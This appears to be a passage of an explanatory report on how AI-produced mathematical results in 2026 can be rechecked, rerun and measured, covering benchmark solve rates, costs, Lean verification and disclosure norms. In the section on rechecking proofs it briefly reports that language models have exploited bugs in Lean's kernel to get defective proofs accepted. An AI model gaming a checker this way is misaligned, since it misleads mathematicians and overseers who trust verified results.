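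Epoch AI's first such collection, which had 50 problems in July 2026, mostly avoids this by asking for an object that a program can check, such as a particular matrix. But the list and the rules have still changed. Epoch AI removed two problems in July because its programs could not detect correct solutions reliably enough, and another because it was not notable enough in hindsight. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but did not solve autonomously. Because it stopped displaying failed AI attempts in June, readers can see which problems AI has solved but can't work out how often each system failed.

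*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a newer test that reports failures. Thomas Bloom chose its 68 conjectures as the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems then open on his website. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, and a program called Comparator checks the result against a fixed statement. Every model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, without human guidance.

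A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, with an interval of 0.8% to 10%. Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) each solved none, with an interval of 0% to 5.3%. At $300 per attempt, Astra's two successes cost about $10,000 each, counting the failed attempts.

Attempts can exceed a published budget. Astra had no public price at the time, so Epoch AI metered it at Sol's price, and most attempts cost $545 to $572, over the $300 limit. Astra solved a third problem in that run for $405, but the researchers excluded that solution because it was over the limit. Including it would have raised the score from 2.9% to 4.4%.

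They also made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, and reported these separately. Over all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once:

| Problem on Bloom's site | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

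Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 got two to five attempts each, and all 172 attempts failed. The chance of success was thus close to 100% on two problems, moderate on three and close to zero on nearly all the rest. Averaging the success rates in the table over all 68 conjectures, with zero for the unsolved ones, gives a pass@1 of about 4.7%, while 7.4% were solved at least once. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 per solved conjecture.

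The 3% probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites the unit-distance disproof, which took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. One mathematician also selected the conjectures from problems that Erdős posed or popularized, so they don't represent mathematics as a whole. Seven of them concern the same kind of object, the Sidon set. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this selection problem by testing models on a random sample of mathematicians' conjectures.

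An earlier test shows that a solve rate depends on what counts as one problem, even with a fixed list and Lean proofs. Chaudhuri (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, reports that an agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine successes belonged to seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of those.

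Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release. This 25% is not comparable with Astra's 3%, because it counts successes by anyone, with any number of attempts and any budget. Still, if OpenAI's October model tried all 68, it solved at most a quarter of them.

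## Judging whether a result can be reproduced

Other people can repeat an AI result in mathematics by rechecking the proof, rerunning the system on the same problem, or measuring its solve rate on new problems. Dozens of people rechecked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day of its release. Rerunning Claude's search or measuring its solve rate would require much more than a copy of the proof.

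### What each kind of repetition needs

| | Recheck the proof | Rerun the system | Measure the rate on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders need | The exact statement, the proof and the versions of any software it depends on | The same model version, prompts, harness and budget | The same system and budget, a new list of comparable problems and the same rule for counting solutions |
| Amount of work | One careful check, or several independent ones | Enough runs to tell bad luck from inability | Hundreds of problems, plus a check of every solution |
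| Main obstacles | Length, skipped steps, hardware | Unreleased or changed models, missing prompts, randomness, cost | All of those, plus an undisclosed original list |
| What success shows | The theorem is true | The system can find this proof | The rate holds for problems of that kind |

Jiang and colleagues describe closed workflows in which a laboratory releases a checked formal proof but not the model, the prompts or the failed branches. Others can then easily recheck the proof but cannot rerun the process that produced it. Jiang and colleagues also count another kind of reproducibility, in which a mathematician reconstructs the argument independently, which takes expertise but no access to the system. Because "reproducible" alone could mean any of these, they recommend that authors name the kind they have achieved.

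### Rechecking a proof

The Riemann proof is the best example so far of a thorough recheck. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, everyone who compiled the code got the same exported file of raw proof steps, so the checking programs all examined the same proof. The programs read this file as plain data, so any malicious instructions in the 17 million lines of source code could not affect them. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) counts six checkers. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

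Boldt cites an August 2026 report on a bug in Lean's kernel, and notes that language models have found such bugs and used them to get defective proofs accepted. A system that makes thousands of attempts against one checker has that many chances to stumble on a bug. If its proofs must also pass other checkers, a defective proof would get through only if every one of them had a matching bug.

The October theorem about the zeros of the zeta function has a Lean proof that at least one outsider has rechecked, according to Leech and colleagues. Few results get this much attention. The 58% of October results that had no complete Lean proof by 10 October need experts to check them.

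Tian and Narayanan give a scale for how far a proof's reasoning has been checked. At A-0, nobody has checked all of it. At A-1, the authors or their collaborators have checked it all, at A-2 an independent expert has, and at A-3 a proof assistant such as Lean has. They rate computations separately, because a proof can combine reasoning and computation. For example, an AI system might reduce a theorem to a million cases and check every case by computer. If an outsider repeats the computation but nobody checks the reduction, the theorem is still unproved.

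A different proof of the same theorem is another kind of support. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has been working on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI. The manuscript is 940 pages long and, by Masullo's account, far from ready. A finished version might help mathematicians understand why the hypothesis is true, but it would add nothing to what they know about Claude.

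### Rerunning the system on the same problem

Outsiders usually can't get the model they would need to rerun an announced result. OpenAI, for example, has not released the model behind its October results. Even a released model may differ from the one in the announcement, as happened with o3. OpenAI also switched to a newer version partway through its work on Navier–Stokes, so there is no single version to rerun.

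The August results are now closer to being repeatable than most. OpenAI produced them with an internal version of Astra, and GPT-6 Astra has since become public. The Lean statements specify exactly what a solution must prove, and the search cost less than $2,000 per result even on the higher reading of OpenAI's figure. But Willison complained on the day of the release that OpenAI had not published the prompts. OpenAI had published a document in which the model used reasoning traces that OpenAI kept private to reconstruct how each proof was developed. An outsider would have to write new prompts, and a failure might be due to those prompts, changes in the model or chance.

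A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a proof on one run and fail on the next. Boldt compares this to chemistry, where researchers describe their setup as fully as they can, even though some randomness will remain. Others can then run the experiment several times and compare the outcomes.

To have a 95% chance of at least one success, an outsider needs enough runs that the chance they all fail is at most 5%. The costs below use the earlier estimate of $50 to $1,000 for an average October result.

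| Chance of success per run | Runs needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | $250 to $5,000 |
| 10% | 29 | $1,450 to $29,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $15,000 to $299,000 |

Five runs of the Navier–Stokes effort would cost about $32 million, even if each had an even chance of success.

One successful rerun is much more informative than one failed rerun. Suppose an observer is unsure whether a system solves a problem in 50% of runs or in 1%. A success is 50 times as likely if the true rate is 50%. A failure is only about twice as likely if the true rate is 1%, so it should barely change the observer's mind. Five failures in a row, however, would be about 30 times as likely if the true rate is 1%.

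Even a reliable system would fail to repeat some of its own results. GPT-5 Pro took the FrontierMath Tier 4 test twice and solved six problems each time but only four in both runs, so it repeated 67% of its successes. Epoch AI's attempts at Erdős problems with Astra allow a similar estimate. Astra solved five conjectures at least once. For those five, the shares of attempts that succeeded add up to 3.17 (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3), and the shares of pairs of attempts in which both succeeded add up to 2.17 (1 + 1 + 1/6 + 0 + 0). Dividing the second sum by the first suggests that if Astra solved a conjecture on one attempt, it would solve it again on another about 68% of the time.

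Both estimates rest on only a few problems. If the October model behaved similarly and made one attempt at each problem, a second attempt at each would reproduce about 250 of the 372 results. Failing to reproduce the other 120 or so would not mean that OpenAI had exaggerated.

### Answers that are already public

Publishing a solution spoils the problem as a test. A system with web access can look the solution up, and a model trained later may have learned it. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* (2025), the tester wanted to know what xAI's Grok 4 could solve "on its own", but the model had web search and often found write-ups of the problems.

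AI systems also find existing solutions that their users didn't know about. Novaknown reports that of the 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems that Terence Tao has tracked, 14 (44%) were already in earlier papers. The October solutions will be far easier to find than those, because OpenAI put them all in one public repository.

Suppose a laboratory trains a new model on that repository and then tests it on the original 4,000 problems. It remembers 80% of the 372 published solutions and solves 5% of the other 3,628 problems:

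- Remembered: 0.80 × 372 ≈ 298
- Newly solved: 0.05 × 3,628 ≈ 181
- Apparent solve rate: 479 ÷ 4,000 = 12%

The new model appears to beat the original 9.3%, though most of its score is memory.

A fair rerun needs a model whose training ended before the solution was published, with web access switched off or limited to a copy of the internet from before that date. Even then, the person who writes the prompt knows whether the conjecture is true. Outsiders can reduce this advantage by using the laboratory's original prompt, which is another reason to publish it.

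### Cases in which someone else got there too

After OpenAI's August announcement, the public models Sol and Fable also proved that nonsofic groups exist, according to thezvi. These are infinite groups that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate, and whether any existed was a long-standing question. This is the clearest case of public models deriving a result after it was announced. Both models were already available when OpenAI published, so they are unlikely to have seen its proof in training. However, they might have found it on the web, and their users knew which answer to aim for. The case shows that public models could prove the theorem once the answer was known, but it does not repeat Astra's run.

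S. Zhou's refutation of Connes's rigidity conjecture, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, is a similar case, though it covers only part of OpenAI's theorem.

More often, a second laboratory gets the same result with a system that is just as closed. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* how Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026 and OpenAI released its own later that day. VP ≠ VNP is a conjecture about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. It says that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent of an *n* × *n* grid in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of *n*.

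In Anthropic's theorem, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as *n* raised to a multiple of (log *n*)^(1/3). OpenAI's has (log *n*)^(1/4) in the exponent. Both exponents grow without bound, which is enough to prove the conjecture, but Anthropic's grows faster, so its theorem is stronger. The difference suggests that OpenAI's paper is not simply a copy of Anthropic's.

This is good evidence that more than one laboratory's model can prove such a theorem, but weak evidence about either system's solve rate. If two laboratories both try every famous problem, they will sometimes solve the same one, even if each fails on most of them. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI's system had produced its proof before Anthropic published.

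Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also returned to Navier–Stokes. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November they announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's. Their result is about the equations and doesn't show whether OpenAI's 10,000 agents would succeed again.

### Measuring the rate on new problems

New problems avoid leaked answers, but measuring a low solve rate precisely takes many of them. For a solve rate of 9.3% on 100 new problems, the 95% margin is nearly six percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish October's 9.3% from 5%. Narrowing the margin to three points takes about 360 problems, and one point takes about 3,240.

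At October's average cost, running 360 problems would cost $18,000 to $360,000. If the system proposed solutions to half of them and a specialist charged $1,000 to check each one, checking would add $180,000. First Proof has the graders and rules for this kind of test, but only ten problems in each round.

The new problems must also be comparable to the old ones, which is harder to ensure because nobody can draw up a list like OpenAI's 4,000 without knowing what was on it. An outside test of the same model could still produce a useful solve rate, but a result of 3% or 30% would neither confirm nor refute the 9.3%. OpenAI could fix this by publishing its list, or at least a random sample of it along with the rule for choosing problems.

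### What mathematicians ask laboratories to publish

Before writing its recommendations of 29 September 2026, AGMAI asked mathematicians how laboratories should release results and got more than 600 replies. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof and takes responsibility for it, the group recommends the usual route of a preprint, peer review and talks. Its more detailed requests concern proofs that nobody yet understands.

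For each such result, a laboratory should publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should formalize the proof as far as possible, say how much it has formalized, and explain how AI came to be used on that problem. A laboratory that releases many results together should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. Readers would learn little about the solved problems from a long list of failures on much harder ones.

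AGMAI also asks laboratories to search the literature for related ideas, write readable papers and deposit them in repositories that no AI laboratory controls. Each paper should have a permanent identifier and a record of later changes. This would help readers recheck results, since they can't confirm a proof that might change without notice.

Alper, Barany and colleagues' *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, asks mathematicians to include a section in their papers on the tools and computing resources they used, and to provide formal proofs where feasible. It criticizes companies for announcing results in press releases and blog posts without the information that scientists need to evaluate them. One of its principles is that understanding a proof should not require "proprietary knowledge or equipment".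 A laboratory can satisfy that principle and still keep its model closed, because readers can follow a published proof without knowing how the laboratory found it.

Boldt argued in August that the norms mathematicians had proposed by then left out the prompts and the exact software. Boldt warns that without these, prompting could become a secret art, as solving cubic equations was in the sixteenth century, when mathematicians hid their methods from rivals. One objection is that nobody asks human mathematicians to document every idea and false start. Boldt answers that people who publish AI-generated proofs have done less of the work and should accept a higher burden of proof. Another reason to ask for a prompt is that it may let thousands of people use the same method on their own problems, while a human author's notes would help readers understand one person's thinking.

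Jiang and colleagues have the most complete checklist, with seven fields:

1. The original problem, its formal version and any differences between them
2. What the checker verified, with which software and assumptions
3. The model, prompts, tools, compute, stopping rules and search budget
4. The problems attempted, failed or excluded branches, rejected proofs and the denominator
5. Where to find the code, logs, data and proofs, and what is missing
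6. What people contributed, and who is responsible for the final claim
7. The search for earlier work, expert reviews and unresolved objections

They add that a full "replay bundle" would include the exact prompts, raw working, tool outputs and unsuccessful branches, where this is lawful and practical.

These lists differ on the items that matter most for a solve rate:

| Item | AGMAI | Leiden Declaration | Boldt | Jiang and colleagues |
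|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name | Tools in general | Exact version | Identifier and settings |
| Prompts | Yes | Not specifically | Yes | Yes |
| Harness | Not specifically | Tools in general | Yes | Yes |
| Compute or cost | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Problems that failed | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Failed attempts at solved problems | No | No | No | Yes |

A laboratory could therefore follow every one of AGMAI's recommendations without saying how many attempts it made at each problem. Readers would know the share of problems solved, but not whether the model usually needed one attempt or fifty. AGMAI could fix this by also recommending that laboratories report the number of attempts.

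Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) covers a meeting of thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry on 22 and 23 October. None of its ten top recommendations mentions prompts or solve rates, but several concern what the profession should reward. It recommends that departments give credit for independent proofs, even when AI-generated work overlaps with them, and for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. That could lead to much more rechecking, because few young mathematicians can spend months on a theorem if only the first proof counts toward a job.

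### How the October release scores

OpenAI published its October results a week after AGMAI's recommendations and said it had drawn on them. "Partly met" in the scores below means that OpenAI followed a recommendation for only some of the results, or in a weaker form than AGMAI wanted.

| AGMAI's request | Score | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Not met | Used an unreleased model |
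| Search the literature and cite related ideas | Partly met | Set up a protocol for citations and promised better ones in future releases |
| Write readable papers | Partly met | Released papers, and promised better exposition in future |
| Use a repository that no laboratory controls | Not met | Used its own GitHub repository |
| Record later changes | Met | Published a revision protocol and a history of withdrawals and repairs |
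| Name the model | Not met | Called it an "internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts | Partly met | Published them for ten results, by Leech and colleagues' account |
| Summarize the reasoning | Partly met | Published ten summaries |
| Give the time taken | Partly met | Announced an average in equivalent hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Estimate the cost | Partly met | Gave the same average, with no price |
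| Formalize as far as possible | Partly met | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of results by 10 October |
| Explain how the problems were chosen | Not met | Kept the list of problems private |
| Count the comparable problems that failed | Partly met | Gave the number tried, but not their difficulty |
| Support human understanding | Partly met | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

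OpenAI met one request, partly met nine and did not meet four. Some of these scores are debatable. A stricter reader could score the prompts "not met", since 97% of results have none. A more generous reader could give OpenAI credit for saying it was still exploring repositories run by the mathematical community.

Which items are missing matters more than the total. Outsiders can't yet rerun any of the 372 results, because they need both the model and the prompt. None of the models is public, and at most ten results have a prompt. Outsiders also need to know how OpenAI chose the problems to interpret the 9.3%, and that information is missing too. The release is strongest on what people need to recheck the proofs.

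Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of the AI industry, took a harsher view in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, published the day after the release. Marcus wrote that the report "would never pass peer review", because nobody outside OpenAI knew the procedure or the architecture. For example, the model might have written each proof in one go, or used Lean repeatedly to find and fix mistakes. This objection is fair, since the two procedures could perform very differently on problems that Lean can't check. Marcus also wrote that "we know nothing about the failure rate". That goes too far, because OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 problems gives a rough failure rate, even if it leaves the difficulty of the problems unclear.

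### What the November announcements disclosed

Two of November's most prominent results, the Riemann hypothesis and the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, came with less information about failures than the October release. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about polynomials, but it implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary one. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced the proof on 6 November in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026).

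| Item | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Paper and Lean code | Lean code and a short note, but no paper |
| Model | Unnamed, non-public Anthropic model | Claude, version unclear |
| Harness | In-house PSI system | Unclear |
| Prompts | None known | None known |
| Human role | One named person reviewed the paper and takes responsibility for it | Alpöge describes guiding the search |
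| Time | Complete proof on the third day of a run | Timeline of 41 days |
| Compute or cost | None known | Not disclosed |
| Other problems tried | None known | None known |

PSI discloses fairly clearly who did what. AI models wrote the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the formal proof, and David Turturean, who built the system, reviewed the paper. These details come from 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Business Insider. After the first complete proof, the system improved the result twice, and the final version passed Lean's proof check.

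Four Stanford researchers who had earlier solved a special case were reading the proof and preparing a shorter account for specialists. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had reason to be careful because he had blogged in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. He accepted the conjecture as proved two days after PSI's announcement, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026).

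PSI ran several instances of the model, and a reader can't work out how many from the "third day" alone. At 50 tokens per second and Astra's price, running ten agents for 72 hours would cost about $6,500, and running 10,000 would cost about $6.5 million. A university department could afford the smaller run but almost certainly not the larger one.

For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge's note describes the human role better than the resources used. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes combining two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and guiding Claude to the right setting for them. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge and suggested, among other things, the length of a chain of transformations that the proof needed. This helps readers judge whether Claude could have done it alone, but a log of the conversation would be much better evidence than one participant's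 memory.

The note's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, points out that Alpöge had access to Anthropic's computing resources and hasn't disclosed how much the work used. The title's claim goes beyond the evidence, since outsiders can't tell without a compute figure whether a $200 plan would have been enough. But the omission does mean that other mathematicians can't judge what a similar effort would cost them.

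AGMAI's detailed requests concern proofs that nobody understands, so they might not apply in full to either result. Turturean has taken responsibility for the PSI paper, so it fits the group's usual route for human authors. The Riemann proof is harder to classify because Alpöge understood at least the main ideas, but no human has read all 17 million lines. Williams expects mathematicians to spend months working out what they contain.

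### Whether it matters that the model is closed

Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, holds that claims about solving a problem with one prompt remain unverified until other people can run the model. The mathematician Daniel Litt thinks the results are worth having regardless, and thezvi reports that he had already called the August results "a big deal".

Sutherland and Litt can both be right, because a theorem can be true and useful while how a system found it remains unconfirmed. The history of the Riemann proof supports Litt. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so a result from a closed model seems to have helped start the work that proved the hypothesis six weeks later. If OpenAI had waited until the model was ready for release, mathematicians might have had to wait for both the result and the proof.

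But Litt's argument doesn't help mathematicians who want to know what the model could do for them. They would need to know whether OpenAI's one-prompt claim is true and how many attempts each result took.

If OpenAI released the model, outsiders could carry out Sutherland's test by running the ten published prompts once each. This would take only about 30 hours of ChatGPT Pro in total, assuming the original results used the average amount of compute. A model that repeats two-thirds of its successes would solve at least five of the ten about 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a model with a 10% chance on each. The main weakness is that OpenAI may have chosen those ten because they worked especially well, so a random sample of the 372 would be better.

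OpenAI could run such a test without publicly releasing a model it considers unready. It could let a few outside mathematicians choose results at random and watch while the company reruns the prompts. This would only partly satisfy Sutherland's condition that others can run the model, but the observers could at least count the attempts.

OpenAI says it follows AGMAI's advice but is not bound by it, and AGMAI likewise states that it has no power over any company's decisions. The group formed after OpenAI approached some of its members about an external advisory board and they chose to set up an independent group instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) expected that laboratories might ignore the group or use its statements for publicity, but joined anyway, reasoning that mathematicians who refuse to tell a company how to do better have little right to complain when it does badly.

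AGMAI wants laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. OpenAI openly disagrees, saying it is important to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics so that it can develop better tools for scientists. It also says it is working to release the October model responsibly. If OpenAI releases a version that has since trained on the October papers, that version could reproduce the result from memory, and outsiders would need the original version to check the one-prompt claim.
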